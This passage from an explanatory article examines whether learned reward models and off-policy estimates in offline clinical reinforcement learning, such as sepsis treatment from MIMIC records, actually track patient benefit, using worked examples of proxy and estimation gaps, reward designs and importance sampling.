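# Learned reward models in offline clinical reinforcement learning, and whether estimated returns track patient benefit

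## Why does offline clinical reinforcement learning need a stand-in for patient benefit?

Offline clinical reinforcement learning uses past patient records to learn rules for treatment. A hospital database shows how sick each of thousands of patients was hour by hour, what the clinicians gave them and whether they lived. An algorithm uses those records to look for a rule that would have done better than the clinicians did. Researchers have tried this on sepsis, mechanical ventilation, schizophrenia, stroke and tube feeding, among other problems.

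Offline clinical reinforcement learning studies usually report their results before any clinician has treated patients by the new treatment rule, so researchers have to estimate how well it would perform. They choose a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of care. Some write it by hand, while others fit it to outcomes, clinicians' choices or notes, which makes it a learned reward. They then estimate the total reward that following the rule would have produced. That total alone cannot show whether it tracks what would happen to patients.

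### The standard sepsis task

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice changes the situation for the next and the outcome may be known only at the end. The algorithm sees only how things turned out, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it sees the correct answer for every example. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built *ICU-Sepsis*, a simulated treatment environment, from hospital records. They point out that after a patient dies, it is generally impossible to work out which steps in the patient's care, done differently, would have led to survival.

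The standard task in offline clinical reinforcement learning is choosing how to treat sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Among other treatments, clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) established the task in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, using 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They divided each patient's course into four-hour steps over at most 72 hours, from a day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after it.

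The *state* is the description of the patient at one step. Komorowski and colleagues used 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory values, and grouped the resulting descriptions into 750 clusters. An *action* is the treatment given over a four-hour step. It combines one of five fluid levels (none, or one of four dose ranges) with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or for assigning a probability to each action. The way the doctors in Boston treated their patients is also a policy, called the clinician policy here and the behaviour policy in the technical literature. A *reward* is a number attached to each step. In this task it is zero until the end of the course, then +100 if the patient survives to 90 days and −100 if not.

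The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a patient's course, with later ones discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which Komorowski and colleagues set at 0.99. A patient who survives after a full eighteen steps has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about 83, and one who dies has a return of about −83. A policy's value is its average return over the patients it would treat. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value.

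A *Markov decision process* combines the states, actions, rewards and discount factor with a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each possible state four hours later for a given current state and dose. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Komorowski and colleagues filled in the table by counting transitions in the records, left out those that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model. They acknowledge that the data only partly represent a patient's true physiology. Two patients in the same cluster can differ in ways that were obvious at the bedside but not recorded in the database.

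Researchers still use this task, with changes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) runs it with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV records and one-hour steps, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) replaces the 25 actions with continuous doses. Rewards also vary. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) gives +15 for survival and −15 for death in hospital, while Choudhary and colleagues give 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting. A return of 10 is fairly good on the ±15 scale but poor on the ±100 scale, and it can't occur on the scale from 0 to 1, so returns can't be compared directly between studies that use different scales.

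### The outcome under the other treatment

Reinforcement learning ordinarily works by trial and error, as when a program plays a game, loses and adjusts. In the offline version, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. Medicine uses the offline version for safety. They note that treating patients with a partly trained policy would be out of the question, and that even a fully trained one is a difficult prospect for clinicians. For the same reason, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which tests one method on simulated robots and then on MIMIC-III, does not evaluate its sepsis policy online.

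Clinical records never contain the outcome a patient would have had under a treatment they did not get. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed him depends on whether he would have been alive that day without it, which nobody can observe. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fact that no one can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

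At each step, a doctor treating a sepsis patient picks one of 25 actions, and the outcomes of the other 24 go unobserved. Over eighteen steps there are 25¹⁸ possible treatment sequences, roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the patient receives only one. A bigger database doesn't reveal any patient's missing outcomes, because each added patient also has only one sequence and one outcome.

Holland shows that when some people receive a treatment and others do not, comparing their results can reveal the treatment's average effect, provided the two groups are alike in other respects. Each individual effect remains unknown. A randomised trial makes the groups alike by assigning treatment at random. In hospital records, doctors chose each dose for a reason, often the severity of the illness, so an analyst has to assume that the database captures those reasons. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in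 *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can verify that assumption.

They also found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a low score. Almost no records existed of very sick patients left untreated and, as they put it, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried," so nothing in the data gave that option the very low score it presumably deserved.

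### Proxy gap and estimation gap

Researchers therefore use a reward in place of patient benefit, and an estimated return in place of the return the policy would actually produce. The methods for estimating that return are called off-policy evaluation.

Patient benefit is what patients would gain in survival, function or quality of life if clinicians followed the policy. Intensive-care databases mostly record physiology, treatments and deaths, and even a reward based on death requires choosing when to measure it. In the MIMIC-III cohort of Komorowski and colleagues, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. The last two figures differ by about one admission in thirteen, and a reward for leaving hospital alive would count most of those deaths as successes.

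There are good reasons to use hospital deaths, even though they are a cruder measure than 90-day survival. Komorowski and colleagues used them in their second database, a large collection from many US hospitals, because 90-day survival was not available there. Raghu and colleagues preferred them even in MIMIC-III, reasoning that much else can affect a patient over three months. An outcome soon after treatment is easier to attribute to the treatment, but it may be less related to what the patient cares about. Gottesman and colleagues warn that short-term goals, such as a particular blood pressure, may not correlate strongly with survival. Learned rewards face the same trade-off, since most are meant to provide a signal earlier than death does.

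Write $B(\pi)$ for the benefit of a policy $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ for its true return and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for its estimated return, all on one scale. Then

$$B(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi) = \underbrace{[B(\pi) - J(\pi)]}_{\text{proxy gap}} + \underbrace{[J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)]}_{\text{estimation gap}}$$

This decomposition only subtracts $J$ and adds it back, but it is useful because the two bracketed terms have different causes. More patients or a better estimator can shrink the estimation gap but not the proxy gap. A reward closer to real benefit shrinks the proxy gap, but can widen the estimation gap if that reward depends on late or rare events.

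Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient leaves hospital alive and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A policy's expected return is then the probability that a patient leaves hospital alive. If we measure benefit as survival at 90 days, we can put both on the same scale, as patients per hundred. The clinicians' row below uses rounded death rates from MIMIC-III and assumes their estimated return is exact. The other three policies are invented.

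| Policy | Benefit (alive at 90 days) | True return (leave hospital alive) | Estimated return | Proxy gap | Estimation gap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 81 | 89 | 89 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Policy A | 80 | 90 | 94 | −10 | −4 | −14 |
| Policy B | 84 | 90 | 84 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Policy C | 83 | 91 | 91 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

For policy A, the gaps are in the same direction and add up, so the estimate overstates the benefit by 14 patients in a hundred. For policy B, they cancel, so the estimate is exactly right. This is luck, and a reader couldn't tell that from the estimate alone.

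The estimates for policy C and the clinicians are both wrong by eight patients, so C's estimated advantage of two patients over the clinicians is correct. Policy B's estimate is exactly right, yet B looks five patients worse than the clinicians when it is really three better. The error in a comparison is the difference between the two policies' proxy gaps plus the difference between their estimation gaps. A comparison can therefore be accurate even when the gaps are large, as long as they are nearly the same for both policies. The gaps differ between A and B, and ranking all four policies by estimated return puts A first and B last, the reverse of their positions when ranked by benefit.

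There is reason to doubt that the estimation gaps for clinicians and a new policy usually match. The clinicians produced the data, so estimating their return is close to averaging what happened, and Gottesman and colleagues could do it with high confidence. A new policy's return is harder to estimate because fewer of the data apply to it the further it departs from practice. Matching proxy gaps are plausible if the new policy resembles current care. They are harder to defend if it earns its reward differently, for instance with fluid doses that keep patients alive through the first days but damage their organs later.

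### Ranking, superiority and death rates

How much accuracy is enough depends on what someone means to do with the number.

Estimated returns need the least accuracy when they are used to rank candidate policies for further study. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which focuses on health-care settings, notes that estimates used for selection need only correlate well with true performance, not match it. It measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the estimated order of the policies with the true order, and regret, which is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one selected. An estimator that is ten points too high for every policy gets a perfect score on both. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports absolute error but notes that this does not directly measure ranking quality.

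Both studies use the true return as the ground truth, so they measure the estimation gap but not the proxy gap. In the table above, policy A has a true return of 90 and policy C has 91. Someone who selects policy A for its high estimate therefore has a regret of only one patient per hundred when measured by the reward, but four per hundred when measured by 90-day survival.

To support a claim that a learned policy beats the clinicians, the estimated difference must have the right sign and exceed any plausible difference between the two policies' proxy gaps. Estimated gains can be small. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applies the standard methods to a stroke registry of 129,000 patients and estimates a gain over clinicians of 0.0069 on its reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.014. A difference of 0.007 between the gaps would eliminate that gain. When the researchers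 added an intermediate reward, the estimate rose to 0.0101 and the p-value fell to 0.0002. They say a reader following standard practice could take this as strong evidence of improvement, but as the title indicates, they attribute it to confounding. The interval and p-value describe sampling error under a chosen reward and set of assumptions, and don't account for the proxy gap.

Larger estimated advantages can also rest on limited information. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an estimated advantage over clinicians of 0.214 (interval 0.091 to 0.300) on 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients. But the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information, is reported to be low for every policy that departs from estimated clinician behaviour.

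Predicting a death rate is the most demanding use, because there the level itself has to be right and errors common to both policies no longer drop out. Some studies do go this far: *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, calibrates estimated returns against the observed outcomes of patients whom clinicians treated. Gottesman and colleagues give a quick way to see what a return implies. With rewards of ±100, a discount factor of 0.95 and an average course of 13 steps, a death rate $m$ corresponds to a value of roughly

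$$V \approx 0.95^{13} \times (100(1-m) - 100m)$$

Their cohort's death rate of 21% corresponds to a return of about 30. A return of 50 would mean that nobody dies, but their model-based method estimated 70 for the learned policy. An error of ten points in the return shifts the implied death rate by nearly ten percentage points.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the best-known result in the field. In the second database, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the clinicians' value at 56.9 and the learned policy's at 84.5. With their discount factor of 0.99 and courses of 13 to 18 steps, 56.9 implies a death rate of 16 to 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who did die in hospital. The learned policy's 84.5 implies a death rate between 2% and slightly below zero. This conversion is rough and depends on the actual length of the courses, but changing the doses of two drugs is unlikely to eliminate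 deaths from sepsis, so the learned policy's estimated value must be too high, whichever policy is better.

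## How are reward functions for treatment learned from patient records?

Researchers turned to learned rewards because hand-designed ones have faults, some of which can be shown with simple arithmetic. A reward can be learned from deaths, clinicians' choices, comparisons between patients or the medical knowledge in a language model, and the source determines what the reward measures.

### Rewards written by hand

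The simplest hand-made reward, used in the standard sepsis task, is zero until the last step, $T$, when it is $+R$ if the patient survives and $-R$ if not, where $R$ is a constant such as 100. The algorithm gets one number for up to eighteen decisions, so a sensible dose is penalized if the patient dies anyway. Many researchers therefore add a reward at every step.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, compare a learned reward with two such step-by-step rewards. One combines the SOFA score, which grades dysfunction in six organ systems, with lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen:

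$$r_t = c_0\tanh\Big(\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t,k}>0]\Big) + c_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t) + c_2\tanh(v_{t+1}-v_t) + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\,r_{\text{outcome}}$$

The first term penalises failing organs, the second a worsening score, and the third rising lactate $v$. The last term adds a reward or penalty for the outcome. Because tanh flattens quickly, the first term penalises one failing organ 76% as much as all six.

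The other uses NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospitals compute from vital signs, running from 0 (normal) to 20. Each step's reward is $-\text{NEWS2}_{t+1}/20$, except the last, which is −1 for a death and 0 for survival. Without discounting, a patient whose score stays at 5 for eighteen steps and who survives has a return of 17 × (−0.25), or −4.25. A patient whose score stays at 12 and who dies at the fourth step has a return of 3 × (−0.6) − 1, or −2.8. The early death therefore has the higher return, which is surely unintended.

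Leaving an outcome out of the reward can do as much damage as weighting it badly. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two dosing policies on records of 47,144 intensive-care stays. One minimised only reported pain, while the other also minimised deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with death weighted ten times as heavily as pain. Patients died more often when clinicians' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and less often when they were closer to the joint policy (−0.316). These correlations partly reflect which patients got which doses, but both policies were trained on the same patients with the same algorithm, so the difference between the policies comes from the reward. Romero-Hernández and Camara traced this difference to how the two policies responded to patients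 with many other illnesses.

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward engineering the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, proposes testing whether small changes in a reward's definition produce qualitatively different policies. If they do, the result shows a problem with the study's specification rather than a best policy.

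### A predicted risk of death

One way to avoid choosing weights is to let the deaths in the records set them. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, did this for 18,200 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. On their clinical colleagues' advice, they fitted a model of death in hospital to a held-out part of the cohort and used its log-odds as the cost of each four-hour step:

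$$c_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of death. Their planning algorithm then looked five steps ahead for the treatments with the lowest total cost. Unlike the ±100 reward, this gives a signal at every step.

This reward is learned from recorded deaths, so it measures how closely a patient's condition resembles that of patients who died. It is a prognosis under the care those patients received. A drug that improved the predictors of death without improving the disease would also improve the reward. Log-odds also give unequal weight to lives saved at different levels of risk. Cutting the risk of death from 20% to 5% saves fifteen patients in a hundred, as does cutting it from 60% to 45%, but the first lowers the log-odds by 1.56 and the second by only 0.61. The policy that scores best on this reward may therefore not be the one with the fewest deaths, even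 if every prediction is right.

### Clinicians' choices

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from recorded decisions, looking for a reward under which those decisions would have been the best ones.

Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, applied it to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors monitor heparin with a clotting time called aPTT, and the hand-made reward in earlier work depends on aPTT alone:

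$$r_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{aPTT}-60)}} - \frac{2}{1+e^{-(\text{aPTT}-100)}} - 1$$

A reward based only on aPTT is close to 1 when aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. Lim and Lee argue that clinicians also consider other illnesses, other drugs and emergencies, which no single indicator captures. They therefore fitted a neural network reward function, $r_\psi$, to the hourly dosing of 1,911 patients in MIMIC-III.

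The method first trains a model that predicts a patient's state an hour ahead. A policy treats simulated patients in that model, and training then adjusts the reward to increase

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_\psi(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} r_\psi(\tau_j)$$

where each $\tau_i$ is a real patient's course under clinicians and each $\tau_j$ is a simulated course under the current policy, with a correction for how the algorithm sampled the simulated ones. The reward rises for what clinicians did and falls for what the policy does instead. The policy then improves under the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

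This reward is learned from clinicians' choices, so it measures what they seem to have been aiming for. The formula does not include how well the patients did. The reward is therefore a guide to patient benefit only if the clinicians were close to optimal, which Lim and Lee justify on the grounds that the records come from clinical specialists.

Lim and Lee checked whether the aPTT reward rose along with the learned one during training. It did, even though the state given to the algorithm left out aPTT. This is decent evidence that the network learned something clinicians care about. It is little help in judging whether the policy is better than the clinicians', because any policy that moved towards their dosing should also bring aPTT into range. Lim and Lee also report a higher treatment success rate than clinicians had, about 60%, with success defined as an aPTT reward above 0.8 for at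 least two hours. But they took the clinicians' figure from real records and the policy's from 36-hour simulations, so the two aren't comparable. A policy trained directly on the aPTT reward with the same kind of simulator did about as well.

Near-optimality is a strong assumption. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that clinical records mix clinicians who intervene at the right moment with others who are late or inconsistent, and that even survivors' courses vary in quality. Good decisions can also look bad when the database lacks what the doctor knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A suits patients with low blood pressure, who are a quarter of the total, and treatment B suits the rest. Doctors always choose correctly,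 but nobody records the blood pressure. Inverse reinforcement learning may then produce a reward that favours B, under which doctors appear to be wrong a quarter of the time.

One study tried to measure how much information might be missing from patient records. Its method fits an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reward, freezes it, and finds the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the doctors' actions look optimal. In a cancer simulator, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more variables. On real records of low blood pressure in intensive care, the ordinary reward matched 63% of clinicians' actions when it had every recorded variable, and the adjusted one matched 89%. Some of that rise was inevitable, since the method can fit 120 coefficients to each stay's own actions. The 63% is more informative because it means that over a third of the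 decisions don't fit the best ordinary reward the method could find. The data can't show whether the doctors were inconsistent or knew something that wasn't recorded.

### Comparisons between patients

A third approach doesn't need good decisions, only a judgement about which of two patients had the better course. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Give each course $\tau$ a total reward $R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $\theta$ the parameters of a neural network. The probability that course $i$ beats course $j$ is

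$$P_\theta(\tau_i \succ \tau_j)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the judgements.

Judgements from experts are expensive, so Tan and colleagues took theirs from discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a hospital stay ends. Their method, CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), covers 25,370 sepsis stays in MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the course from 1 to 5:

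- 1: death after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline
- 2: death after a prolonged or largely irreversible illness
- 3: survival with a poor outcome, such as new dependence on dialysis
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

It also rated how informative each note was about sepsis treatment, from 0 to 1. The researchers paired higher-scored stays with lower-scored ones and minimised a weighted version of the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a small penalty on large rewards:

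$$w_{ij}\log\Big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j))}\Big), \qquad w_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\eta_j, \qquad m_{ij}=m_0+\alpha\Delta_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two scores and $\eta$ is the informativeness rating. With $w=1$ and $m=0$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The weight makes a pair scored 5 and 1 count four times as much as a pair scored 5 and 4, and the margin $m_{ij}$ pushes the first pair's totals further apart. The learned reward needs only the 48 recorded variables and the doses, so a policy can use it without the notes.

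Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians, while exact agreement was 72% and 74%. Part of that agreement was easy to reach, because the summaries show whether the patient died, which alone separates scores 1 and 2 from the rest. Agreement on informativeness was lower, at 0.661 against 0.684. Because the clinicians and the model judged the same notes, the comparison can't show whether the notes describe the quality of treatment accurately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) cautions that feedback from a language model is a learned judgement and may carry that model's biases, unlike a verifiable reward.

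On held-out patients, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the language model's scores. Tan and colleagues also compared each reward's total with outcomes:

| Reward | Death | Days alive without organ support | Discharge score | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.30 |
| Survival or death only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| SOFA–lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
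| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| CN-PR with shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

CN-PR's correlation of −0.57 with death is close to the strongest possible here. If a fraction $p$ of patients die and few totals are tied, even a reward that ranks every survivor above every patient who died has a rank correlation of only about $-\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. About 15% died here, so the limit is about −0.62. By the same arithmetic, CN-PR ranks the survivor higher in about 96% of pairs made up of one survivor and one patient who died. Two of the hand-made rewards reach the limit, which is expected because both include the outcome in their last step.

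The result also held in a hospital on another continent. Tan and colleagues retrained the reward on the variables that MIMIC-IV shares with a database of 4,404 Amsterdam patients, then applied it there without further fitting. Its correlation with death was −0.69, where the higher death rate among those patients set a limit of about −0.72. CN-PR predicts survival very well in both hospitals.

Some of the other columns are less independent than they appear. The language model's instructions explain how to interpret where a patient went after discharge, which is also what the discharge score is based on. The reward network takes the vasopressor dose as an input, so a correlation between the reward and the dose isn't surprising.

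Hindsight is harder to remove, because whoever writes a discharge summary already knows how the stay ended, and the scoring scale puts every death below every survivor. If two patients in the same condition receive the same reasonable treatment and one has a worse outcome by chance, every step of that patient's treatment contributes to a lower total. The scale also contains a value judgement. It scores discharge to a hospice at 3, above any death in hospital, while the discharge score used for checking gives both zero. As Zhao notes, learning a reward from preferences or language doesn't remove such choices.

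### Reward code from a language model

In *medR*, a language model writes the reward function itself, as computer code. It first receives summary statistics for each variable, including how often the value is missing and how it correlates with death and with treatment. From these it picks a handful of variables, by majority vote over repeated runs, and clinicians check the selection. It then fills in the parts of this formula:

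$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\, C(a_t)$$

$$\Phi(s_t,t)=\delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\, S_f(v_{t,f})\, U_f(\Delta t_{t,f})$$

The potential $\Phi$ is a single number for how healthy the patient looks. For each variable $f$, $S_f$ scores how close the value $v$ is to normal, $U_f$ shrinks as the measurement gets older, and $\omega_f$ is a weight. The factor $\delta(t)$ shrinks over the stay to discourage long stays, and $C$ is a penalty for the doses given. In a sample reward for sepsis, mean blood pressure scores highest at 75 mmHg, $U_f$ falls by almost two-thirds in six hours, and $\delta$ halves every 48 hours.

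Rewarding changes in health has a sensible motive. A bonus for every hour at a good blood pressure would pay a policy for keeping a patient stable without making them better. But adding up the rewards with discounting makes nearly all the potentials cancel:

$$G=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\lambda\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C(a_t)$$

The patient's starting health is fixed, so a policy can affect only the final potential and the drug penalty. In the sample code, the penalty for one hour at the highest dose of both drugs is 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a potential of at most 1 before decay, perfect health after 72 hours adds 0.99⁷² × 0.5^1.5, or about 0.17, to the return. If the code subtracts the dose penalty in full, as its template does, the penalty for a single early hour of maximum treatment is larger than the reward for a complete recovery three days later. *medR* reports that its policies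 give lower doses than those trained on hand-made rewards and presents this as efficiency. With these numbers, low doses would be expected whether or not they were good for patients.

The cancellation also limits inverse reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a difference of potentials to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Many rewards therefore explain the same clinical decisions equally well but can assign the same patient very different returns.

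To choose among candidate functions, *medR* computes three correlations across past patients. *Survival fitness* compares the total reward with a score that combines survival and the share of time the patient's SOFA score stayed near its starting value. As printed, the formula uses the absolute difference, so a patient whose organs recovered quickly would score lower. *Confidence fitness* is higher when total rewards are lower for patients with older measurements. *Competence fitness* compares the total reward with improvement in vital signs minus a penalty for dose. An algorithm finds the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three measures, and the researchers choose the one closest to the ideal. For sepsis, the chosen reward scored 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69.

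The supervision comes from a language model's medical knowledge, filtered by these correlations. The resulting reward measures how normal the patient's readings are and how little treatment was used. The second and third correlations mostly confirm that the code follows the prompt, which required a discount for old measurements and a penalty for doses. The first does test the reward against outcomes. It includes death, which the reward leaves out to avoid hindsight; *medR* argues that a training signal should depend only on what was known when the decision was made. *medR* also reports large gains over clinicians, estimated by weighted importance sampling, which reweights past patients. But these estimates use a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so they measure gains in care as defined by that reward.

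### Ranking patients and ranking treatments

The outcome checks for CN-PR and medR compare different patients, but a policy needs a reward that ranks the treatments available to one patient. A reward can rank patients by outcome almost perfectly and still rank the treatments for one patient in reverse order.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the database, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are severely ill and half mildly ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% in the severe group and from 10% to 5% in the mild group. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

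| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Mild | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 100 | 20 |

A one-step Bradley–Terry reward can be fitted to these patients by preferring survivors to those who died. If one treated and one untreated patient are picked at random, the chance that only the untreated one survives is 0.41 × 0.80, or 0.328, and the chance that only the treated one survives is 0.59 × 0.20, or 0.118. The best-fitting reward is therefore higher for withholding the drug than for giving it, by log(0.328/0.118), or about 1.02. This reward predicts these patients' survival correctly, but a policy trained on it would withhold a drug that works. More patients wouldn't help, because the reward already fits the data as well as it can.

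CN-PR is open to this error because its reward depends on both state and action. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the reward fell consistently as fluid and vasopressor doses rose, while for those with scores above 15 it favoured moderate doses over minimal ones. Tan and colleagues consider this pattern clinically plausible, and they may be right, since unnecessary fluid can do harm. But the same pattern would appear if doctors gave higher doses to patients who worried them for reasons not recorded in the 48 variables. The control with shuffled scores can't separate the two explanations, because shuffling breaks both the link between scores and good treatment and the link between scores and mild illness.

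Tan and colleagues also trained policies on each reward and asked whether patients did better when their clinicians' doses were closer to a policy's. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and baseline severity. For each standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy, patients had 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support, compared with 0.62 for the policy trained on survival alone. But the CN-PR policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so distance from it partly measures how much treatment a patient received. And a day on vasopressors can't count as a day without organ support, even if the vasopressors helped the patient. The researchers describe these results as associations and don't claim that following the policy would improve outcomes.

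Training on comparisons between treatments for the same patient would avoid much of this. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from overrides, cases where a clinician rejects an AI system's recommendation and does something else. Each override compares two options for one patient at one moment, and the clinician chooses before anyone knows the outcome. However, collecting overrides requires a system already in clinical use, and they still reflect the clinician's opinion of which treatment is better.

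## How is a policy's return estimated without treating anyone?

After choosing a reward, researchers must estimate the return a policy would earn when no clinician has followed it. In most studies this estimate is the main evidence. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 health-care studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulated environment and three tested their models in a human trial.

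The usual methods reweight past patients, simulate new patients with a model fitted to the records, or fit a function that predicts returns directly. Some combine two of these. Each relies on its own assumption in place of the outcomes nobody observed.

### Reweighting past patients

*Importance sampling* averages the returns of past patients, but a patient counts for more if the new policy was likelier than the clinicians to choose the treatments that patient received. At each step, divide the probability of the recorded action under the new policy $\pi$ by its probability under the clinician policy $\pi_b$. Multiplying these ratios over the whole course gives the patient's weight:

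$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad w=\rho_1\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_T$$

Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted returns by the number of patients, $n$. Weighted importance sampling divides them by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_iG_i,\qquad \hat J_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose four patients each face two decisions about a drug. Clinicians give it with probability 0.5 at the first decision and 0.2 at the second, while the new policy gives it with probability 0.8 at both. For a patient who got the drug at the first decision, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the clinicians' at that step is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The return is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

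| Patient | First decision | Second decision | Ratios | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drug | Drug | 1.6 × 4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| B | Drug | No drug | 1.6 × 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | No drug | Drug | 0.4 × 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| D | No drug | No drug | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 |

The weighted returns add up to 6.9. Ordinary importance sampling divides this by 4, which gives an impossible survival rate of 172.5%. Weighted importance sampling divides it by 8.5, the sum of the weights, which gives 81%. But patient A has three-quarters of the total weight, so the estimate would have been 6% if A had died.

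The ordinary version is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. The weighted version is biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the data grow. Its estimates vary much less and always fall within the range of the observed returns. Most clinical studies use the weighted version for these reasons.

Both versions assume overlap, meaning that clinicians sometimes chose the treatment the new policy would choose for similar patients. They also assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, since hidden confounding distorts the weights. Finally, they require the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment, which no database records. Researchers estimate these probabilities by counting actions in each state or by training a classifier, and the errors multiply across steps. If the estimated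 probability of a patient's recorded treatment is 10% too low at each of 18 steps, that patient's weight is 6.7 times too large.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add the requirement that the estimate use different patients from those used to learn the policy. They also describe a step-wise version, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. The weight on a first-day reward then doesn't depend on whether clinicians agreed with the policy on the third day. The step-wise version makes no difference in the standard sepsis task, where the only reward comes at the end, but it helps when a learned reward model scores every step.

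### How few patients decide the estimate

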